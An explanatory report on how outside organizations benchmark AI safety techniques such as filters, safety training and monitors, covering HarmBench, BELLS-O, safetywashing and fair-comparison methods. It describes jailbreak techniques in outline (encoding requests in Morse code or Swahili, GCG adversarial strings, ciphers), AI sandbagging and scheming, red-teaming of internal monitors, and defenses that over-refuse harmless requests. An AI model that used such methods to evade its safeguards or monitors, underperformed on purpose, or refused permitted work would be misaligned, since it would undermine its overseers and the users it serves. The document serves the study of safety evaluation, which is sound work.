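# Third-Party Organizations That Benchmark AI Safety Techniques

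## Testing a model and testing a safety technique

In third-party benchmarking of AI safety techniques, outside organizations compare methods for making AI systems safer. A safety technique here is any such method that a developer can apply to more than one model, for example a filter or a way of training. A third party is an organization that neither developed nor sells the technique or the model under test. Most outside testing of AI instead takes a single finished model, such as a new release from OpenAI or Google, and measures how dangerous or well-behaved it is. Testers may conclude that the model is fairly safe without learning which of the developer's methods made it so, information that anyone choosing among the methods needs.

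### The main families of technique

A filter (some papers say guardrail or supervision system) is a separate system that reads a model's inputs or outputs and flags or blocks harmful content. If someone asks a chatbot for bomb-making instructions, an input filter can stop the message before the model receives it, and an output filter can stop the answer if the model writes one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, rates filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse. However, filters need extra computing power, and some attacks get past them.

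Safety training changes the model itself. In its main form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the training pushes the model toward the kind they rate highly, so it learns to decline the bomb request. In adversarial training, developers also create inputs designed to make the model misbehave, then train it to handle them. They need an example of a failure before they can train against it, so someone who finds a new failure first can exploit it before they do.

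Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data. A model that was never trained on virology papers should be less useful to someone planning a biological attack. According to Bengio and colleagues, filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviors, and sorting a huge dataset is expensive and error-prone. A related training method, unlearning, tries to suppress the knowledge after the model has acquired it, but so far the results have not been very robust.

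Other techniques detect problems in a model. Researchers can train a monitor to recognize patterns in the intermediate numbers a model computes while writing an answer, such as the pattern that accompanies a deliberately false statement. These monitors can detect deception efficiently, but current ones are unreliable. Tests for hidden behavior are designed to reveal what ordinary questioning does not, such as sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability on a test, possibly to avoid restrictions. To check for sandbagging, a tester might give the same test twice, adding a note the second time that high scorers will face restrictions, and compare the scores.

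A product on the market rarely relies on a single safety technique. A deployed model's safeguards are all the protections its developer puts in and around it, typically safety training, an input filter, an output filter and some monitoring. Engineers call this layering defense in depth. If one layer fails, another may still work. But layering also makes measurement harder, because an outsider who tests the product is testing every layer at once.

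### Benchmarks and their scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a metric that turns performance on them into a score, often with a public leaderboard. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 79 percent rely mainly or wholly on the share of items passed or failed.

Two such shares matter for a filter or detector. The detection rate is the share of harmful items it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. A filter that flags 90 of 100 harmful messages and 5 of 100 harmless ones has a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent. Neither number means much alone, since a filter that blocks everything has a perfect detection rate. A false-positive rate that looks small on a balanced test set can also produce mostly false alarms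 in use. If only 100 of 100,000 messages are harmful, the first filter catches 90 of them but also blocks 4,995 harmless ones, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms are correct.

Evaluators usually test a model by trying to jailbreak it, which means finding an input that gets it to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Users have jailbroken models by putting a forbidden request into Morse code or Swahili, or by splitting it into steps that look innocent. Many current models resist most of these older tricks, but attackers keep finding new ones. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that work. For a model, a lower rate is better.

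Each of these scores needs a baseline, a simple or existing method that testers compare with the new technique. For a specialized filter, a fair baseline might be a general-purpose chatbot asked whether a message is harmful. If the chatbot does as well, the filter is worth using only if it is faster or cheaper.

### What varies and what stays fixed

A technique benchmark compares two or more safety techniques while keeping the model, test items, attacks and judging method the same, so that the tester can attribute differences in score to the technique. This is easy for filters, because the tester can run each one over the same messages without a chatbot. Comparing training methods takes more work, because the tester has to train several copies of one model, each with a different method, and then attack them all in the same way. That requires either the developer's cooperation or open weights,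 which are model parameters that anyone can download, run, inspect and retrain.

In a model evaluation the finished model varies, and its safeguards vary with it. A little notation shows what goes wrong when people read such a result as a verdict on techniques. Write S(m, t) for the score of model m with technique t. An evaluation of two finished products yields S(m₁, t₁) and S(m₂, t₂), and the difference between them has two parts:

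S(m₁, t₁) − S(m₂, t₂) = [S(m₁, t₁) − S(m₁, t₂)] + [S(m₁, t₂) − S(m₂, t₂)]

The first bracket is the effect of swapping the technique on one model. The second is the effect of swapping the model under one technique. The evaluation yields only their sum, and the two can pull in opposite directions. A technique benchmark measures the first bracket directly. (Its value may differ from model to model, so a careful tester repeats the swap on several.)

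*HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, is a clear example of model evaluation. They ran 24 language models from 2024 through five safety benchmarks and ranked them. On one benchmark, where 1 is the safest possible score, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.981 and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, scored 0.451. These results are useful to someone choosing a model, but the two companies trained different models on different data by different methods, so the gap cannot be credited to any one method.

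Part of such a gap may reflect the models' capabilities rather than their safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reports tests by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, of how much four models knew about chemistry and how often they complied with dangerous chemistry requests. OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each complied with fewer than 15 percent of the dangerous requests, but o1 answered 70 to 75 percent of the chemistry questions correctly and Gemini only 45 percent. Bowen and colleagues conclude that a model can appear safe merely because it is not very capable, in which case the test does not show whether its safeguards would hold on a stronger successor. They had no access to versions of the models from before safety measures were added, so the chemistry questions stand in for what the models could do without those measures.

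### HarmBench and the dispute over what it measures

The definition is hard to apply to some benchmarks, and the best-known example is HarmBench, which researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and several universities released in 2024. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, wanted to standardize the testing of automated jailbreaks. Earlier papers had used at least nine different test set-ups, and their results were not comparable. Even the length at which testers cut off a model's answer before judging it could change the attack success rate by up to 30 percent. HarmBench fixes that length, along with a list of 510 harmful behaviors such as writing a program that secretly records keystrokes. In each run, an attack method turns each behavior into test inputs, the target model answers them, and a classifier judges whether each answer attempts the behavior.

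Mazeika and colleagues presented HarmBench as a benchmark for both attacks and defenses, and ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defenses. It does work as a benchmark for attacks, because it tests different methods on the same models. But nearly every defense it tested was a finished model. The top two of the five most robust defenses it lists are Meta's chatbots Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 2 13B Chat. Results varied a great deal between model families and hardly at all with size within a family, so Mazeika and colleagues conclude that training data and procedures matter far more than size. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't identify which procedure made the models robust.

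The one exception was a form of adversarial training called R2D2, which the paper also introduced. R2D2 keeps updating its stock of hostile inputs with GCG, an automated attack that searches for strings of text that get past the model's safeguards. The researchers applied R2D2 to Mistral 7B, a small open-weights model, and compared the result with Zephyr 7B, a chatbot that others had built from the same model without R2D2. The R2D2 version did better against every attack. This comparison has the form of a technique benchmark because the training method varies while most other things stay the same.

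Two years later, in *BELLS-O*, a Paris safety center's benchmark of filters, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) instead classified HarmBench as a test of the language model. They object to the common practice of running HarmBench's attack prompts through a filter and reporting how many it catches. Attack programs often optimize those prompts against one particular model, so the filter's score partly reflects that model. HarmBench's scoring rules don't fit filters either, because they judge whether a model did something harmful, while a filter only has to recognize that something is harmful.

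The objection does not extend to HarmBench's list of behaviors, since Waibl and colleagues drew on HarmBench when they collected plain harmful requests for their own dataset. HarmBench also has a simpler problem, which would remain even if none of its prompts depended on a target model. All of its behaviors are harmful, so it cannot measure a false-positive rate, and a filter that blocked every message would get a perfect score.

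Others have mostly treated HarmBench as a test of models. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) says it focuses mainly on a model's ability to refuse harmful requests under attack, but also finds it valuable for developing defenses. Current practice has moved further toward testing models. The *HarmBench* page from AIMS, a Stanford lab, lists results for 81 models that received each request directly, without any of the original attack methods. It marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models well.

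It seems more useful to classify a benchmark run than its dataset. Running HarmBench on 33 finished models is a model evaluation, while running it on one base model trained in two ways is a technique benchmark. HarmBench is a decent benchmark for training methods, but a poor one for filters until someone adds harmless requests and attacks that do not depend on a particular target.

### Bundles, and developers who test themselves

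Rankings of deployed safeguards come closer to the definition because they test protection, but they still don't meet it. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) scores four leading models by the estimated cost of finding a reliable jailbreak, using the same attacks under the same conditions. But each entry is a bundle that may include refusal training, filters and monitors that read the model's reasoning, and no two developers use the same bundle with the same model. A low-ranked developer learns that a rival's product is harder to break, but not which layer to copy. Finding that out would require an ablation, a test with one component removed, and outsiders can seldom switch off part of a company's product.

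In the remaining hard case, the test has the right form but the tester is not independent. Developers often compare their own new method with older ones on a single model, with everything else fixed. In the R2D2 experiment, which is of this type, the people who invented the technique also built the benchmark and picked the comparisons. Their headline result concerns GCG, the attack that R2D2 trains against. It succeeded 5.9 percent of the time against the R2D2 model, compared with roughly 31 percent for the two Llama 2 models. The improvement was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, as the paper openly reports. The paper also changes the baseline, using Zephyr for robustness but a different chatbot, Mistral 7B Instruct, for usefulness. On a test of general conversation, the R2D2 model scored 6.0 and Mistral scored 6.5. None of this makes the result wrong, but an outsider with no stake in R2D2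 might have led with a different attack.

Companies that sell safety products have a more obvious stake in the results. The AI Guardrails Index compares 24 filters and similar products, but Waibl and colleagues point out that its publisher sells such products and that the publisher's own rank at the top of most categories. The index benchmarks safety techniques and may be accurate, but it was not produced by a third party.

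### Two models, two filters

An invented example shows how far a model's score can mislead readers about a technique. Company A sells a chatbot with filter X, and company B sells one with filter Y. A tester sends each product the same 1,000 harmful requests. A's product returns 50 harmful answers and B's returns 60, so A ranks first, and a reader might conclude that X is the better filter.

Now suppose the tester could look inside. A's model refuses 900 of the requests by itself and writes 100 harmful answers, of which filter X stops half. B's model refuses only 400 and writes 600 harmful answers, of which filter Y stops nine in ten. If each filter would do equally well on the other company's model, the full set of results looks like this:

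| Harmful answers that get out, per 1,000 requests | With filter X | With filter Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 50 | 10 |
| Model B | 300 | 60 |

The public ranking shows only the 50 and the 60. Filter Y stops far more harmful answers than the other filter on either model, but it is part of the product that ranked last. A's lead of 10 answers combines a 40-answer disadvantage from its filter with a 50-answer advantage from its model. Even the full table is not enough to decide which filter to buy, because every request in the test was harmful and Y may also block many harmless answers.

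## Which organizations compare techniques, and what rewards them

Very few organizations compare safety techniques as their main work. Nonprofits, universities, government institutes and companies have all published such comparisons, but alongside other work, usually testing models, inventing their own techniques or advising on policy. They have mostly compared filters.

### Nonprofits and universities

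CeSIA (Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA), the Paris center behind BELLS-O, probably comes closest. It published a first benchmark of filters, BELLS, in 2024, a second version in 2025 and BELLS-O in 2026. For BELLS-O, Waibl and colleagues tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including general-purpose chatbots prompted to act as filters. But CeSIA's launch post, *Announcing CeSIA*, lists technical research as only one of four areas of work, beside teaching, policy and public outreach. In a recent CV, CeSIA's director Segerie (2026) describes a team of seven with three policy tracks, on French AI governance, the EU AI Act and international agreements. The three jobs that CeSIA advertised in spring 2026, in *How to prevent AI's 2008 moment*, were in policy analysis, communications and operations. Of the three people who wrote BELLS-O, only Mariaccia lists CeSIA as an affiliation. Waibl and Michalak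 took part through SPAR, a supervised research program, so it is unclear who would keep the benchmark up to date.

Comparing techniques is a small part of the research at FAR.AI, a Berkeley nonprofit. It mostly tests models and their safeguards by attacking them, either for a developer before a release or for a public ranking such as its AI Security Leaderboard. It also develops attacks and detection methods. FAR.AI has more than $30 million in new funding, according to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*.

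The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) builds benchmarks and also invents techniques. The first two research highlights in its *Center for AI Safety 2024 Year in Review* are circuit breakers, a CAIS method for interrupting a model as it starts to produce harmful output, and WMDP, a set of questions that measures hazardous knowledge. WMDP is also a benchmark for unlearning methods, and the same team developed one such method, RMU, alongside it, according to an abstract on the website of MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. The HarmBench benchmark was likewise released with a technique, R2D2. CAIS therefore isn't a third party in comparisons that include its own methods, although others can use its benchmarks to make third-party comparisons.

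EleutherAI, a research group that works largely through a public Discord server, mainly supplies materials for other people's tests. It describes its work as training and releasing the models, datasets, evaluations and tools that the field needs. For *Deep Ignorance*, its study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, EleutherAI trained and released several versions of a model with different amounts of filtering. On its page for one version, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, it invites outsiders to attack the models and complains that there is no standard benchmark for tamper resistance, meaning how well a safeguard survives retraining.

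University groups write many of the papers in this area, usually to introduce a new dataset. *GuardSet-X* (2025), for instance, tests filters against written safety policies from many domains. Some of its co-authors work at Virtue AI, which has its own filter, so academic work is not always third-party. Academic comparisons also go out of date quickly, because researchers get more credit for new datasets than for rerunning old ones.

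### Government bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) mainly tests what new models can do and how they behave. It also tests developers' protections against misuse, as AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* explains. Its red team's page lists 14 posts from February 2025 to November 2026, none of which announces a ranking of safety techniques. Other AISI work is among the most relevant by any government. In 2025 it tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging in an auditing game, in which one team prepares models that hide their abilities and another tries to identify them. In October 2026 it examined data filtering in openly available protein models. The filtering removed the targeted abilities and left others intact, but its effects did not necessarily last through further training. AISI also maintains ControlArena, a software library for repeatable experiments on containing AI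 agents that might act against their users.

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the national standards agency. The two institutes' joint work evaluates models. In 2026 they found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models at cyberattack tasks. More broadly, NIST writes measurement standards and voluntary guidance for AI.

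The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has compared filters at least twice, and it sells none. *GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024) combined 40 datasets into one benchmark for filters. The center's later paper, *On Guardrail Models Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (2025), tested 15 filters with typos, ciphers, role-playing and other disguises. A single adversarial token, a fragment of text added to mislead the filter, fooled them 44.5 percent of the time on average. Comparing filters is a very small share of the center's work, because it advises the Commission on science across all of EU policy.

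### Consortia and companies

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, is best known for hardware speed tests. It has also released an early version of a benchmark that measures how well AI systems resist jailbreaks, described in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*. The main metric, the resilience gap, is the drop in a system's safety score under attack. A developer could use the benchmark to compare two techniques on one model, but MLCommons designed it to measure whole systems.

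Commercial testers also concentrate on models. Scale Labs' *Fortress* tests whether models refuse requests that threaten national security without also refusing harmless ones. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models by ability, speed and price, has also compared filters, in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA. Its *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* covers 7,232 prompts and includes several of NVIDIA's own filters. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently and does not consider it a full benchmark. Sendín's *Inside AI Guardrails* (2026), written for the consultancy ML6, tested filters on 80,000 Dutch prompts and found that Cisco's did best.

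### How large is the shortage?

Several groups have written that the field lacks good comparisons. Bassani and Sanchez wrote in 2024 that the lack of a standard benchmark made it hard to compare results from different papers on filters. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025), Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn counted one public, independent benchmark of filters, which covered few systems and scenarios. Artificial Analysis still finds no common standard.

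These complaints deserve some skepticism, because each one introduces the complainant's own comparison. CeSIA's launch post presented BELLS as the first framework of its kind. A few months later, the Joint Research Centre presented GuardBench, and IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* called GuardBench the first independent measure of filters. By 2026 at least six groups had published comparisons of filters, though some of them also sell filters. The shortage looks more serious for other techniques, such as training methods and tamper-resistant safeguards, where outsiders have published far less.

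The usual explanation for why the shortage would persist combines four claims about incentives: no single beneficiary has reason to pay, alarming findings about new models attract more reward, laws and company policies call for other kinds of test, and developers keep their best techniques to themselves. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

### Who would pay

A published comparison is what economists call a public good, because anyone can use it without leaving less for others. In a hypothetical case, a thorough comparison of filters costs $300,000 and saves each of 1,000 companies $1,000. The work is worth doing because the total benefit is $1 million, but no company will spend $300,000 to save $1,000, and each would rather wait for another to pay.

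The problem is less severe for filters than the example suggests, because some buyers will pay for an answer. A hospital choosing a filter has to weigh missed harms against false alarms, and Artificial Analysis offers advice on that choice. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, the policy writer Anton Leicht distinguishes evaluations of broad safety risks, which need political support and grants, from narrower assurance services that companies buy in their own interest. His essay is about tests of models, but the distinction fits techniques too. Many businesses buy filters, whereas a method for detecting sandbagging has only a handful of possible customers, all large developers that can test it themselves.

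Commercial demand also affects what testers measure. One category in Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* measures how well a filter stops a chatbot from discussing a company's competitors. That result matters to a retailer, but it doesn't show how well the filter protects against biological weapons.

Sellers can also fund tests, since a good ranking is valuable advertising. A week after the GuardBench leaderboard opened, IBM published an article announcing that its filters held six of the top ten places. A seller that expects to lose has no such reason to support a test. CeSIA has tried to charge some of the beneficiaries directly. Its BELLS-O software is free for noncommercial use, and Waibl and colleagues ask companies to contact CeSIA about a commercial license. But the leaderboard is public, so a company that only wants to know which filter won can read it for free.

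Comparing techniques is a public good, so governments are the obvious funders, and they do fund some of it. AISI gave BELLS-O a grant. In February 2026 it also announced the first 60 projects of the Alignment Project, a research fund for which it and its partners had raised £27 million. But that fund supports alignment research in general, and grants to invent new techniques don't pay for comparisons of existing ones. Filters are therefore more or less the only techniques whose comparison has a dedicated funder.

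### What gets attention

Leicht argues that the press and social media currently favor dramatic findings about what a new model can do, and that subtler findings get lost. He writes that a headline about a scheming model is almost as good if the model schemes 1 percent of the time as if it does so half the time. Developers can benefit too, because a frightening result implies that their model is powerful. They also influence which results reach the public by choosing who gets access to the model and what goes in its system card, the document that accompanies its release.

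Comparisons of techniques often produce less newsworthy results. In BELLS-O, the five best filters for model outputs detected between 94.3 and 96.1 percent of harmful answers, and the useful differences were in speed and false alarms.

But comparisons can alarm people too, and some organizations present them for that purpose. CeSIA's launch post justifies technical research partly as a source of "new narratives" for its discussions of AI risk, and it uses BELLS to argue that safeguards have many gaps. The post reports that every filter in the first BELLS detected fewer than 34.2 percent of jailbreaks on at least one dataset. FAR.AI's ranking of deployed safeguards is even more dramatic. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, breaking Grok 4.5 across every domain tested cost an estimated $58, while the two strongest models had no reliable jailbreak below $14,000. The demand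 for dramatic results may therefore do less to prevent comparisons than to make testers emphasize failures over which technique to use.

Leicht's account is plausible, but the essay doesn't support it with a count of news stories or grants. It also gives little support to the idea that funders prefer alarming results. Leicht credits safety-minded funders with sustaining long-term evaluations that the market would not pay for, and the British grant for BELLS-O funded a fairly undramatic project.

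### What laws and company policies require

Leading developers have written policies for deciding when a model needs extra protection. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of those developers, describes the usual procedure. The developer first tests whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability. If it has, the developer adds protections, checks how well they work and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

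According to the Forum, developers test protections separately as well as together, because separate tests make it easier to find the weak component. They may also bring in outside red teams or pay rewards for reported flaws. So company policies cover tests of protections as well as models, but these tests only need to establish whether a company's own protections are good enough for a particular model. A developer can establish that without trying anyone else's protections.

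Much the same holds for the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Those with the most capable models commit to safety mitigations that suit the risk and withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking. The Code's examples include filtering the training data, filtering inputs and outputs, and training the model to refuse. It also calls for independent outside evaluators to test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searches for a qualified evaluator and finds none. Signatories have to show that their mitigations are adequate, but not that they work better than the alternatives.

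The Code could still create some demand for comparisons. Waibl and colleagues matched their categories of harm to three of its risks (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) so that companies could use BELLS-O to show that a filter covers those risks. But the EU's own spending on evaluators tends to support other work. Segerie directs the organization with perhaps the best independent benchmark of filters, and Segerie's CV lists a role from 2026 to 2028 as an official evaluator for the EU AI Office, in a consortium that studies manipulation risks. That work centers on modeling the risks and doesn't involve benchmarking filters.

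According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits by outside evaluators. California's SB 53 of 2025 already requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of their mitigations. This requirement covers safety techniques, but only those that a developer has chosen to use. An auditor could find that a company's filter catches 80 percent of dangerous requests without learning that another filter would have caught 95 percent.

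Mandatory audits might temporarily reduce the number of comparisons of safety techniques, because both need the same skilled testers. Demand for those testers is already growing without a mandate. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with third-party evaluators.

Two proposals would bring regulation closer to comparing safety techniques. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, recommends that developers report how their safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, including their false-positive rates. FAR.AI suggests that governments buy only models that meet a minimum standard of protection, and has drafted one based on defenses already in use. Both would make companies' protections easier to compare, but mostly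 as whole sets rather than individual techniques.

### What developers share

Some important techniques are unavailable to outside testers. BELLS-O leaves out Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained on examples generated from a written set of rules, because Anthropic runs them around its own models and does not offer them separately. Anthropic has published papers about the method, but testers need a working filter, and if they rebuilt one from a paper, any bad result could be disputed.

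Developers sometimes let outsiders examine internal tools. AISI's red team has attacked the monitors that frontier companies use internally, and AISI published early lessons from that work in July 2026. An attack on one company's monitor helps that company fix it, but to compare monitors, a tester would need two companies to let it run both on the same records and to accept that the other company's might look better.

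Outsiders can test many techniques without such permission. Many developers sell access to their filters or let anyone download them, which is how CeSIA could test so many. EleutherAI's filtered and unfiltered models are also free to download, and outsiders with enough computing power can compare published training methods on other open-weights models. In these cases, a developer's reluctance to share can't explain the shortage, and a lack of money and staff is the more likely cause.

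## What makes a comparison of techniques fair

A tester who has working filters and an open-weights model can still easily rank the techniques wrongly. A fair comparison uses the same model, tasks and scoring throughout, and tunes every technique with equal care. It reports side effects as well as the harm prevented, and includes enough tests to rule out luck. If people will try to defeat a technique, the comparison must also test it against an attacker who knows how it works.

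### The same model, and the charge of safetywashing

Testers who compare techniques on different models risk crediting a technique for results that come from a more capable model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safetywashing* that a similar confusion affected much of the field. Safetywashing is their word for presenting gains in general ability as progress in safety. For example, a developer might train a larger model, see its score rise on a truthfulness test and announce a safety advance, when the model only knows more facts.

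To find out how many benchmarks allow this, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as math and reading. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to condense the 12 scores into one ability score per model, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the scores. They calculated the rank correlation between this ability score and the scores on each safety benchmark. The correlation is 100 percent if both put the models in the same order, zero if the two orders are unrelated and −100 percent if they are opposite.

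TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, correlated 81 percent with ability, while the tests of ability correlated only 67.5 percent with one another on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to ability or to the computing power used in training. This criticism applies much less to jailbreak tests, where the correlations ran from −28 to −43 percent, meaning that more capable models did somewhat worse.

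Newer data support the general point. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with the models' ability, positively or negatively, than with scores on other benchmarks with the same label.

Testing techniques on the same model partly answers the objection that safety scores reflect a model's general ability. If a tester puts two filters around the same chatbot, the chatbot's ability cannot explain why one filter does better. Ren and colleagues give the example of calibration. A calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. A common measure, the Brier score, mixes calibration with accuracy. Across language models, its correlation with accuracy was 95.5 percent, so it mostly reflected how much each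 model knew. But Ren and colleagues accept that it may isolate calibration when researchers compare several calibration methods on one model.

Starting from the same model is not enough to make a comparison fair when the techniques change the model itself. One training method may teach its copy of the model more facts than another does, and raise its truthfulness score that way. The tester therefore has to measure general ability before and after training. Ren and colleagues also doubt that researchers will keep the model fixed once a benchmark becomes popular, because improving the model is an easy way to improve the score. They prefer benchmarks designed to control for ability.

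A result from one fixed model may also not hold for another. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared methods for training a model on examples of good answers or on people's preferences. Of the five methods tested at both 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, SimPO came last on the smaller model and first on the larger. The scores were for math problems, not safety, but a tester using only the smaller model would have recommended against the method that did best on the larger one.

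### The same tasks and scoring

Two attack success rates can have the same name but measure different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one jailbreak method succeeded on 89 percent of harmful requests and another on 31 percent. The first method had 392 tries at each request and kept the best answer, while the second was judged on a single answer. A request with a 1 percent chance of working on each try has a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 tries. The same mismatch can also make a defense look stronger than a rival if its inventors allowed one try per request and the rival's inventors allowed 50.

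Using the same grader for everything does not guarantee equal treatment either. Suppose that a share *a* of a system's answers is truly harmful. If the grader catches a share T of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share F of the harmless ones, the tester will on average observe

observed rate = T × a + F × (1 − a)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half the answers from each of two systems are harmful, and the grader is right 80 percent of the time on both. Yet it labels 46 percent of the first system's answers harmful and 60 percent of the second's. These figures imply that the grader flags 76 percent of harmful answers and 16 percent of harmless ones for the first system, against 90 percent and 30 percent for the second. A defense that changes the style of a model's answers, say by adding warnings, could cause such a gap without changing how harmful they are. Chouldechova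 and colleagues therefore recommend checking the grader's errors separately for each system.

The format of a test matters too. Desai and colleagues found that a shared format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by a language model, predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared subject did. If a tester scores one technique on multiple-choice questions and another on free answers, the difference in scores may come from the formats rather than the techniques.

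### Baselines tuned with equal care

Most methods have settings that someone must choose, such as how much each training step changes the model. Inventors usually know their own method best and have a strong incentive to make it work well. If they run the older method on its default settings, the new one may win only because they put more effort into choosing its settings.

The clearest evidence comes from general machine learning. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compares optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one, AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that changing a single setting in a widely copied AdamW recipe could make training twice as fast. After they tuned all the optimizers carefully, none was more than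 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the advantage fell to about 1.1 times for the largest models they tested.

Giving every method identical settings does not make a comparison fair, because different methods work best with different settings. For example, the best value for a setting called weight decay was about 0.1 for the optimizer AdamW and 0.6 for a rival, Lion. Li's study also has this weakness. Its main runs all used the same learning rate, which may partly explain SimPO's poor result on the smaller model.

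Safety papers have the same difficulty. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) compares ways to keep a model safe while users train it further. It reports an attempt to reproduce a rival method, SaLoRA, which scored below every other baseline in the paper's set-up, and omits it from the comparison. This was arguably better than printing a misleading number, but readers can't tell whether SaLoRA is weak or the set-up did not suit it. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) does better by matching the number of training steps, batch size and scale of the learning rate across methods. This stops one method from winning through extra training, but does not ensure that each runs at its best.

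A third party has less reason than a method's inventors to favor it, but may also understand it less well. A sensible safeguard is to give each method the same number of trial runs on separate practice data and let its inventors check the settings before the real test.

### A ranking that reverses twice

A hypothetical example shows how much these choices can matter. A tester trains one copy of a model with an established method, Old, and another copy with a newer one, New. The tester then sends each copy 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests.

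| Method | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old, default settings | 120 | 20 |
| New, tuned | 80 | 30 |
| Old, tuned | 50 | 150 |

With Old on its default settings, the model gives 120 harmful answers using Old and 80 using New. The tester then spends as much effort tuning Old as New's inventors spent tuning New, and Old's count falls to 50. But the tester chose the settings by looking only at harmful answers, and the model now refuses 15 percent of harmless requests when using Old. It refuses only 3 percent when using New, so most companies would prefer New.

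How much the refusals matter depends on who uses the product. If 1 percent of 100,000 requests are harmful, tuned Old prevents 30 more harmful answers than New but refuses 11,880 more harmless requests, or 396 for each additional harmful answer prevented. That would be unreasonable for a homework helper but might be acceptable if the harmful answers concerned biological weapons. The tester can partly avoid arguing over this trade-off by setting both methods to refuse the same share of harmless requests, perhaps 3 percent, and then comparing how many harmful answers each gives.

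### Harm prevented and its price

Some popular scores hide how often a model flags safe behavior as unsafe. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models decide whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models they tested. Reporting the false-positive rate alongside F1 would expose such a program.

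Besides refusals, a full comparison needs to measure side effects on general ability and running time. According to *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), standard safety training improves several safety scores but often reduces general ability. Other defenses leave the model unchanged but take longer to run.

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) measured safety, refusals of harmless requests, capability and resource use together. The researchers applied 11 defenses to six small open-weights models and tested them on five public datasets. One of these, XSTest, pairs unsafe questions with harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. The researchers used the unsafe questions to measure safety, and the harmless ones, along with ordinary user requests from the Open Assistant dataset, to measure refusals. The language model GPT-4o-mini classified each answer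 as a full refusal, a partial refusal or compliance, and the researchers checked 200 of its labels by hand. The other three datasets tested math, professional knowledge and instruction following. The study also measured input and output length, delay and energy use.

The results for Mistral 7B, with full refusals only, show how different the trade-offs can be:

| Defense on Mistral 7B | Unsafe questions answered | Harmless XSTest questions refused | Math problems solved | Output length (tokens) |
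| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.0% | 0.4% | 55% | 436 |
| Self-Defend | 1.0% | 80.8% | 1% | 468 |
| PriorityGoal | 10.6% | 6.0% | 48% | 340 |
| PPL | 27.5% | 11.6% | 55% | 480 |
| SmoothLLM | 27.5% | 2.4% | 44% | 2,627 |

Self-Defend, which has the model examine a request before answering it, has an excellent result in the first column, but the model refused four in five harmless questions and could barely do math any more. On Llama 3.1 8B, the same defense cut unsafe answers from 7.5 to 1.5 percent, raised refusals from 4.8 to 17.2 percent and did not affect the math score.

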